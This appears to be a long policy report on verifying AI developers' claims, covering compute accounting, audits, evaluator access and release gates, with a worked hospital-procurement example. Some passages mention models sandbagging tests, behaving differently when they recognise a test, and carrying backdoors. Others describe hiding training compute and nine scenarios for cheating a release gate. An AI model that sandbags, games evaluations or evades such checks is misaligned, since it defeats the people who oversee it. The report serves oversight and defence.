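Suppose that the operator of the same data centre declares one training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier confirms it. The chips ran for 72 million chip-hours in total. How many of those the declared run explains depends on the best utilisation that the verifier thinks the operator could have achieved:

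| Assumed best utilisation | Chip-hours the declared run needed | Share of all chip-hours | Operations that fit in the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 million | 69% | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 70% | 36 million | 50% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 90% | 28 million | 39% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

An honest operator that reached 50% utilisation would pass if the verifier assumed 50% or 70%, but would come under suspicion if the verifier assumed 90%. However, assuming a low figure would help an operator that had secretly found a way to run its chips more efficiently. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping operators to reach it. The verifier could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce.

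Repeated operations also make declared compute harder to check. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The chip performs these operations twice, but they count only once towards the model's declared total. If a chip performed 1.3 operations for each one declared, the run declared at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have used 1.17 × 10²⁶, and a verifier who estimated operations from electricity use would find 2.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained. An agreement could cap the ratio or forbid repetition entirely, which would make training considerably less efficient.

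Electricity use is an imprecise measure of compute because the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the type of work, the clock speed and the cooling. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

### Chips nobody declared

The calculation covers only the chips the verifier knows about. In the 70% example, the 7.8 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations are too few for a forbidden run, but an operator could add another 3 × 10²⁵ at a secret site and pass 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter limit for each part of the check, such as half the overall threshold, or 5 × 10²⁵. The verifier would then have to match 81% of the declared data centre's capacity over the 30 days.

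To find secret sites, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and several small sites can work together on one model. Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to the data centre and confirm that they stay there. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to locate.

A developer can also hide a training run by splitting it among honest suppliers. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that used about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. If the developer bought those jobs from different cloud companies, each company would see what looked like an ordinary customer, unless the companies shared their records.

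### What regulators can check today

Ansari's April 2026 review found that rules in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that companies report themselves. None had an independent technical way to verify that the figures were right or that companies had disclosed every relevant training run. The European Commission can now ask developers for information, but the developers would still supply it themselves.

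Some parts of compute accounting are nonetheless close to ready:

| Method | How ready is it? |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now, according to Ansari, but they do not cover companies that own their chips |
| Inspectors count chips in a known data centre | Feasible in under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Electricity meters | Usable now for rough checks, but nobody has published how often they raise false alarms (Ansari) |
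| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | 95% accurate with cooperative customers, but untested against customers who try to evade it (Ansari) |
| Replaying declared work | Needs research (Ansari) |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more years to become widespread (Ansari) |

The methods that are ready show how much computing a company could have done, and those that show what it was for mostly need research. The ready methods could still expose some false declarations. The hospital group could ask its supplier's cloud company to confirm the bill for the fine-tuning, which would help with declaration (d). If the supplier rented eight H100 chips for ten hours, it had 80 chip-hours, enough for at most

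80 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

A model card that declared 10²¹ for those ten hours would be wrong. A bill doesn't show compute bought through a second account with another cloud company, so it is better at exposing exaggerated figures than understated ones.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check both how much compute was used and what it was used for. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case and monitor everything going in and out. The processors in a data centre could combine their records into a signed statement such as "this model used fewer than X operations" without revealing the exact number. They could also certify that a given set of chips had never been used to train a model above a threshold. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its signing key. Petrie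 and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

Verification is easier between regulators and companies than between the rival states that most of this research covers. Ansari argues that a safeguard against a company only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Regulators would still need legal authority to install meters, visit data centres and obtain cloud companies' records.

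### Training spread over many sites

A developer that wanted to avoid inspection could train one model on many small groups of chips in different places. This was once impractical because training relied on chips constantly exchanging data over the very fast connections inside a data centre. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a number of steps, then sends a compressed summary of the changes to be averaged with those from other sites.

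Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled what this would cost. The study assumes a proposed treaty much stricter than any current law, under which operators would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The developer stays below that limit at every site, connects the sites by ordinary 100-megabit internet, and has up to two years:

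| Training compute | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent compute in one well-run data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The training compute in the first column already allows for the operations wasted when the sites' copies of the model drift apart. The last column also allows for the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient. A developer who spends $3.8 billion therefore gets a model about as good as one trained with a fifth of the compute in a single data centre.

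This is a serious objection to rules based on the size of a data centre, particularly for training runs of around 10²⁵ operations, where evasion costs about three times as much as ordinary training. The figures for 10²⁶ are much less certain. Rahman based the model on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and the largest published run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Rahman also assumes the developer can find enough good training text and all sites finish their work on time.

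Under current laws, a company would have little reason to distribute training to hide its compute use. The EU and California do not require companies to register groups of chips, so a company could train in one large data centre and report less compute than it used. Satellite images can show that the building exists, but not how many of its chips were used to train a particular model. For now, the lack of compute accounting in known data centres is a bigger problem for verification than distributed training.

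Rahman also rates possible countermeasures, with separate ratings for private groups and for states:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
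| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Slowing connections to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American household has a much faster connection, and the sites could be hidden among ordinary homes. Limits make more sense inside a data centre that inspectors already visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with connections between groups fast enough to send out text answers but too slow for training. If each chip wrote 1,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, a group would send out about 2 megabits per second. The limit would have to be close to that figure, because Rahman's sites need less than 40 megabits per second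 to pass 10²⁵.

Older chips such as NVIDIA's A100 have a lot of memory for their speed, so 50 of them stay under a computing limit of 16 H100s while holding more than three times as much of a model. The memory rule would close this loophole by requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations by about half. The developer would also need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and so more staff who might report it.

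Rahman considers chip tracking especially effective because distributed training is so inefficient that the developer needs more chips in total. But most chips already in use lack the features needed for automatic location checks, and a developer can combine old and new chips in one run. If a register began with new chips, developers could therefore keep using unregistered older ones until those wore out or became too slow to be useful.

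## What do independent auditors add?

Even with complete training logs and a genuine test score, the hospital group would not know whether its supplier had chosen a sensible test or ignored a warning from its own staff. Checking such things takes expertise and access to the company's people and records. Four common declarations depend on this:

| Declaration | What an outsider needs to check it |
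|---|---|
| We ran the right tests | Knowledge of the danger and of how someone might cause the harm |
| We reported all the important results | Logs of every test run, including those that went badly |
| Our safeguards work as described | The live product, and permission to try to defeat its safeguards |
| We followed our own safety framework | Dated decision records, and interviews with the people who approved the release |

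In the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, for example, the public could see only that the system cards did not include the tiers. An auditor could have asked for the internal assessments and spoken to the staff responsible.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out how such audits could work. They define an audit as an independent third party using non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Brundage works at AVERI, which took part in Google's double-blind tests, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models. They could gain from a larger market for audits, but they are frank about what audits miss.

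### Why auditing one model is not enough

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways it happens. The auditor may examine the well-guarded public model while staff use a riskier internal one. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat helps with it in small steps inside a larger program. Or the company may protect its public service well but its weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

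The proposed audits cover a company's models and products, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. A gap in any of these can undermine good findings about the others.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. Auditors at higher levels see more and take less on trust. The cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still takes on trust |
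|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on and off; selected internal documents | The company's written statements, and that staff do what the documents describe |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; compute and decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is deceiving the auditor |
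| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any system, decision or member of staff | That the monitoring works, nobody has tampered with the hardware supply, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and hardware samples to take apart | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

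AAL-1 audits are the proposed baseline for all frontier developers because auditors can already do them. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. These audits can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its documents. They can't detect deliberate concealment, and some other industries would not call such a limited check an audit.

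AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The main difference from AAL-1 is that the auditor relies mostly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for unfavourable results that the company left out, and checks that customers are using the model it examined. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, so cost is a weak reason for a large developer to refuse.

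Cost is a much better reason for the hospital group's supplier to forgo an audit than for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for frontier developers that keep their weights private, and a small company that fine-tunes an open model could hardly afford a $300,000 audit. The group could instead pay a specialist to spend a few days reading the fine-tuning logs and questioning the engineers under a confidentiality agreement, though this would not cover the base model's training.

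### Why the top two levels are out of reach

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors need to be confident they have seen everything that matters. This is very hard, because an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safeguard in seconds. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers. They also suggest compute accounting and proof of training, but neither is ready for frontier-scale use.

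Auditors also need to see confidential information without being able to leak it. One option is to divide the most sensitive information among several vetted people. Another is to run tests in protected hardware, as in Google's pilot, though it covered two evaluations, not a company's whole operation.

Someone also has to notice changes as they happen. US regulators place their own staff inside nuclear plants and large banks, and AI auditors could likewise place staff inside AI companies. Engineers could add data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, so that outsiders could receive reports on what a data centre was running but could not send commands back.

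In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, provided large investments began soon. The second date looks optimistic if AAL-4 needs tamper-resistant counters inside chips, which Ansari expects to take years to become widespread.

### One claim at four levels

A developer might declare that "this model does not materially raise biological risk", meaning that the model would not make it much easier to make or release a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.

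At AAL-1, the auditor uses its own private questions to test a version of the model that does not refuse, then tries to get past the safeguards on the public version. It also reads the company's risk assessment. If it finds nothing, it can report that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence of substantial help. A more skilled team might have found more in three months, and the auditor has to rely on the company's statement that no stronger version exists.

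An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's biology tests and read the logs. If the company ran a test eight times and published only the lowest score, the auditor should be able to see that in the logs. The auditor would ask the biosecurity staff whether anyone had objected to the release, and look for signs that the model deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging). The auditor could still miss an internal version of the model that the company had trained further on biology data and never mentioned.

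An AAL-3 auditor would have access to that internal version and could use compute accounting to look for others, but might still miss a small fine-tuning run on biology papers if the company were determined to hide it. AAL-4 is meant to detect even a hidden run like this, using attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and several audit teams independent of one another.

No level settles how much extra help counts as "material", or whether a written test predicts what a person could do in a laboratory. If it doesn't, an AAL-4 audit would only make it almost certain that the company ran a poor test honestly, so other experts need to see enough detail to judge the test for themselves.

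### What a report has to contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and asks the developer for six kinds of information:

1. Threat: which harm the test relates to, what score would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, and a sample question with the model's answer.
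2. Test: how many questions there were, of what type, and who or what marked them.
3. Elicitation: the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to bring out its full ability.
4. Results: the average or best score, the uncertainty, and the number of runs.
5. Comparison: how well people did on the same test, or why the developer used another comparison.
6. Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

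Suppose a developer reports only that its model scored 40% on a biology test. Readers may not recognize the score as a warning unless they also know that experts average 38% and that the developer had decided beforehand that only a score below 35% would rule out a dangerous ability.

Small changes to a test can also mislead readers. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one, to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have been an improvement, but a reader who did not know about the change could wrongly compare the score with earlier ones.

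When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body. They also stress that the standard assesses the reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could describe a bad test in full and meet every requirement, although experts could then see that the test was bad.

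A reader also needs to know what the model can do when its safeguards fail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results for a version that refuses nothing as well as for the version on sale:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses harmful requests | Probably safe to sell access to, and to publish the weights |
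| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model comes out |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses harmful requests | May be safe behind a restricted API; the weights must stay secret |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

A developer that tests only the finished product cannot distinguish the first row from the third. For example, the hospital group's 97% refusal score does not show how harmful the answers would be in the other 3% of cases, or after someone had trained the refusals away. Testing without safeguards is also limited, because testers can never be sure they have brought out everything a model can do.

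Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that few covered tests of a model both with its safeguards and in a version that refuses less. OpenAI's report on o1 covered both. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Anthropic's weapons-related tests of Claude 3 and 3.5 used only a "low-refusal" version, and Anthropic did not state how often it still refused. DeepSeek's card for its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. These models are now old, but the distinction still matters when reading a system card.

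### How much evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators of frontier models often work below even AAL-1. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

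The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, unless a company uses the exemption for similarly safe models, but gives few technical details. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. For a small update or a low-risk model, evaluators might need only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers. For a big jump in ability, they would get grey-box access, which adds substantial information about the model's training and safeguards and some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. If the release decision depended on the evaluation, they might get white-box access, which is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

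An evaluator with more access and time may find a dangerous ability that a quick test missed, or discover that a fault in the test caused an alarming result.

An evaluator with access to a model could leak a way around its safeguards, or work out its size and design from its word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, staff vetting and records of who opened which file. They suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms to reduce the time these measures take up for the developer's staff.

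### Required and promised audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from January 1, 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The Act also requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework from that date. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

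The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies, which protects secrets but makes the audit harder to check later.

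The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls, and describes its own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

This is mainly an audit of compliance. For the biological claim, it should show whether the developer assessed the risk as it had promised in its framework, but the auditor does not have to repeat the tests. A developer could therefore receive a clean report by following a weak framework. The framework, and so the audit, only has to cover models above the compute threshold. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards but does not set an assurance level. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set of criteria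 detailed enough for frontier AI, so the depth of the first audits may depend largely on who does them.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* reports that it calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's controls and monitoring work as intended, and for an independent board committee to receive the findings. The accord has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or which standards they will apply. A company could therefore comply with either a thorough AAL-2 audit or a short review by a firm it favors.

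Anthropic had gone further in one respect eleven days earlier, when it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators from the consulting firm would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The evaluators' access resembles what AAL-3 requires, but there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

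In their Carnegie report on California's SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence about risks while policymakers are still unsure what to require. They conclude that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", because a "trust but verify" policy depends on people who can verify.

### Objections and replies

A long-standing objection to private auditing is that the audited company pays the auditor. Enron's and Wirecard's auditors failed to stop major frauds, and Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors that earn most of their income from a few large clients. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a company in order to be hired again.

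Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows the difficulty of finding an independent auditor. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, NPR reports. On the day the arrangement was announced, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators without significant other business with AI developers, a standard Accenture does not appear to meet.

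Auditors that refuse payment from AI companies can still have ties to them. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing it uses, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer of auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. This nonprofit, with government-approved standards, could accredit auditors, have a second auditor repeat an audit, and withdraw accreditation for poor work. They also want public lists of auditors' financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. An overseer would make careless or lenient audits riskier for the auditor, but it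 would probably need new laws, and conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing despite the Board's oversight.

Strict independence rules shrink an already small pool of auditors. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them, and may still own shares in those companies. One compromise is to let former employees do narrow technical jobs on audits led and signed by someone without such ties. Training university researchers as part-time auditors could add people faster than waiting for new firms to grow.

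Secrecy also means the public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it cannot see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

Giving auditors better access does not fix weak tests. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, concedes part of the point. He told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test setting, and some models recognise tests and may behave differently. But he thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current models are not cheating on tasks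 in pursuit of long-term goals. The objection applies mainly to predictions of how a model will behave. An auditor does not need a mature science of evaluation to find out whether a company left out a bad result or overruled its own safety team.

Audit findings also go out of date. If an Illinois auditor reports in January and the developer releases a new model in February, the next audit may be eleven months away. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state which model version, safeguards and uses each finding covers, and that the finding lapse when any of these changes materially. Matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, might need review only once or twice a year, while a new model or a serious incident would trigger another review. Software would monitor everyday changes to filters and settings. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count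 as material, so for now the audited company may decide.

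## How does a release process require evidence?

Developers and buyers can set their own rules for when an old finding no longer counts as evidence. They can build these rules into a release gate, the step at which a person or program decides whether to release, buy or install a model. A model that lacks the required evidence does not pass.

### The promotion gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate for companies that build on models, datasets and software from public sites. Every outside file must pass the gate before anyone uses it for training, fine-tuning or deployment. Tan and colleagues call declarations "claims" and list six about training and six about release:

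| Training claims: how the maker produced the artifact | Release claims: how someone can use it safely |
|---|---|
| Datasets, their versions and how the maker sampled them | Name, version and hash, with the signer's identity if there is one |
| Training scripts and configuration | File format, excluding formats that can run hidden code |
| Software libraries and environment | Whether the files include custom code |
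| Settings such as the learning rate and random seeds | Results of security scans |
| Type of chip and its driver software | Results of basic tests |
| Start and end times, with hashes of the logs and output files | Permissions it needs, such as network access |

The maker signs the training claims together with the artifact's hash. The release claims arrive as an AI bill of materials with the scan reports attached. The gate then makes up to four checks:

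1. It checks the format of the claims and files, and refuses unsafe ways of loading a model.
2. It verifies the signatures and training records, if there are any.
3. It scans the software packages and model files for malicious code without running them.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from security tools that watch the artifact run.

The outcome is to allow the artifact, quarantine it or block it. In each case the gate writes a record that software can read.

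Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public site. The model's file format allows hidden code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and records the missing claims, the scan results and the possible remedies, such as repackaging the model in a safe format. If the company can also load the model in an isolated test environment and the model unexpectedly tries to contact the internet, the gate blocks the model. Quarantine is useful because missing evidence may only mean that the maker was careless.

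This gate is mainly meant to stop malicious files. It requires only a summary of basic tests, so a buyer that needs a safety evaluation has to add one. Scans also cannot reliably find a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a rare trigger, so the design limits the network and file access of models that have passed.

The paper is four pages long and reports no results. It proposes to measure how many steps of known attacks would trigger a check, how much delay the gate adds, and how often it stops harmless files. This lack of testing is common in the field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions.

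### Nine ways to cheat a gate

The most useful later measurement comes from Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*. Repeating every test after every small change is expensive, so their gate accepts an earlier result if it meets six conditions:

1. Someone with authority to sign this kind of result signed it.
2. The test followed the current rules for that test.
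3. The result concerns the same intended use and risk level.
4. The hashes of everything the test depends on match the version up for release.
5. The result is not older than the policy allows.
6. The result is a pass.

They compared this gate with two weaker ones that resemble common practice. The first releases a model when every scheduled test has passed. The second checks for a signed pass for every required test, but not who signed it or which version it covers.

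| What someone does | Gate that trusts the schedule | Gate that checks signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents a fairness result for the old dataset | Releases | Releases | Stops |
| Reuses a result from a different deployment | Releases | Releases | Stops |
| Edits a failed privacy result after signing | Releases | Stops | Stops |
| Signs a pass for their own team's model | Releases | Releases | Stops |
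| Presents an expired result | Stops | Releases | Stops |
| Releases under a policy that has since changed | Releases | Stops | Stops |
| Declares a high-risk system to be low-risk | Releases | Releases | Stops |
| Never runs a required test | Releases | Stops | Stops |
| Changes something the test depends on but nobody listed | Releases | Releases | Releases |

The full gate stopped eight of the nine scenarios, the signature gate three and the schedule gate one. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla wrote both the gate and the scenarios, so these results don't estimate how well the gate would stop real cheats. The gate also relies on signing keys not having been stolen and on authorised testers reporting what they measured. The comparison still shows how little a valid signature achieves if nobody checks whose it is and what it covers.

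The ninth case can happen without dishonesty. To find out how often it does, the researchers replayed 38,083 code changes from 714 public machine-learning projects. Each project lists what every step depends on, and software reruns a step only when something on its list changes. This avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of changes the software would have reused an outdated result. A manual check of 40 such cases suggested that about a third plausibly affected the result. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence, had the highest rate, with 4.9% of reused results outdated.

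One of the projects produces initial property valuations for Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 staff corrected a line in the script that measures how evenly the valuations treat different properties. The script was not on the project's list, so the standard command would have reused the old figures and a gate would have accepted them. Staff added the scripts to the list that August, and the replay found no out-of-date results in the next 141 changes.

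Software can build most of this list by tracing which files each program imports. Doing so cut the share of changes with out-of-date results to 0.4%, while raising the share of steps rerun only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Spot checks are a weaker remedy. If a gate reruns a random 10% of the tests it would otherwise reuse, a faulty list has about a 35% chance of going undetected over ten releases.

### Rules for missing, weak and expired evidence

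A buyer should decide what evidence each declaration needs before seeing what the supplier has, because a buyer who waits is more likely to accept whatever the supplier offers. These requirements should also turn vague standards into numbers. For example, the EU AI Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness, and the system in *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) requires a company to state its pass mark and the reason for it. The system stores both with the result.

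Missing evidence should never count as a pass. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that marks a case with no measurements as "not evaluable" and cannot promote it. Ordinary software often lets such cases through. On GitHub, for example, a required check counts as satisfied if it was skipped (Kainan and Hershman, *Agentic process evidence*, 2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate that blocked code changes until the fault had been reproduced, but stopped enforcing the rule when a program it needed was missing. A release team can catch such failures by deliberately withholding a report or breaking a check and seeing whether the model still gets through.

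A declaration that would remove an evaluation needs stronger evidence than one that only adds information. A supplier that misstates a model's energy use gives the buyer a wrong figure but doesn't affect the safety tests, whereas one that wrongly declares that nothing has changed causes the buyer to skip a test. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate applies this reasoning to risk levels. A low-risk label shortens the list of required tests, so it needs its own evidence.

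*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a proposed system for checking the work of AI agents, ranks evidence in six classes by how difficult it is to fake. The weakest is an unsigned report from whoever did the work, followed by the same report with a signature. Next are a statement signed by an outside witness and a receipt from an outside system with no stake in the result, neither of which outranks the other. Hardware attestation is above these, and cryptographic proof is at the top. *RAILS* requires a higher class when more value is at stake or the action is harder to undo. A buyer still has to check whether the evidence is relevant. For example, a hardware-attested test score does not help verify a licence.

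The party that gains from a declaration should not be the only one to sign it. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an AI agent can deploy software only with signed statements from three separate systems: one that tests the code, one that records its review and one that scans it for security flaws. A missing or expired statement blocks the deployment.

Evidence should expire when the product changes, even if the weights stay the same. In Paul and Nandy's example, a financial chatbot looks up answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after its assessment, staff update the documents, and the share of answers with made-up content rises from 4% to 9%. Their gate compares the collection's hash with the one from the assessment and requires a new assessment if they differ. Results also need a maximum age, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards. The test should be repeated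 when a result expires, but evidence that contradicts a declaration, which Sokolov labels "contested", should block the model until the supplier has explained it.

People should sign and log every waiver. A waiver may be justified when, for example, an urgent security fix cannot wait for a full trial. It should identify the exact version by its hash and state which evidence is missing, why, who accepted the risk and when the waiver ends. Without this record, the next person to look may assume that the model passed. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes recording the authorisation for every override in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) would let an automated gate tighten its own policy but require human approval to loosen it.

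### The hospital's model at the gate

Suppose that the hospital group sends its supplier a list of required evidence and sets 96% as the lowest acceptable refusal rate. An outside laboratory ran the safety test for the supplier and signed a report that includes the hash of the model's files. The supplier sends this report with whatever else it has:

| Declaration | Evidence offered | Result | Decision |
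|---|---|---|---|
| (a) These weights are the ones we tested | The laboratory's signed hash | It matches the group's download | Allow |
| (b) We started from this named base model | The supplier's signed training record, and the public weights of the base model | The group compares the two sets of weights and finds a close resemblance | Allow |
| (c) We fine-tuned on this one dataset only, and its licence permits our use | The supplier's training log, and a licence label on the dataset's page | The log does not rule out other data, and the page has no licence text | Quarantine until the supplier shows the licence or the owner's permission |
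| (d) The fine-tuning took this much compute | The cloud company's bill | It fits the declared figure | Allow, since no test depends on it |
| (e) The model refuses 97% of the requests in a named safety test | The laboratory's signed report on 500 requests | The report is genuine but does not record the system prompt or filters | Accept only for the product as tested |
| (f) Nothing material has changed since the test | The supplier's own signed statement | Too weak to replace a test | Rerun the safety test |

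The rerun is necessary because of declaration (f). Accepting (f) would remove a test, but its only signer is the supplier, who benefits from it. The matching hash does not cover the system prompt or filters.

The group therefore sends the 500 requests to the product as the supplier now delivers it, and counts 470 refusals, or 94%. The typical chance error in the difference between two such runs is

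√(0.97 × 0.03 / 500 + 0.94 × 0.06 / 500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points,

so chance is an unlikely explanation for a fall of three points. The gate blocks this version. The supplier discovers that an engineer shortened the system prompt after the laboratory's test, a change that nobody had thought material. It restores the old prompt and adds the prompt and filter settings to its signed manifest. A second rerun gives 97%.

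Declaration (c) is still delaying the purchase. The group also tests the model on its own patient messages, in case the supplier trained on the test's questions, but this cannot show whether the dataset's owner licensed its use. If nobody can show that the owner gave permission, the group should choose another model, because a waiver signed by the hospital cannot grant rights that belong to someone else.

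### When an AI model reviews the evidence

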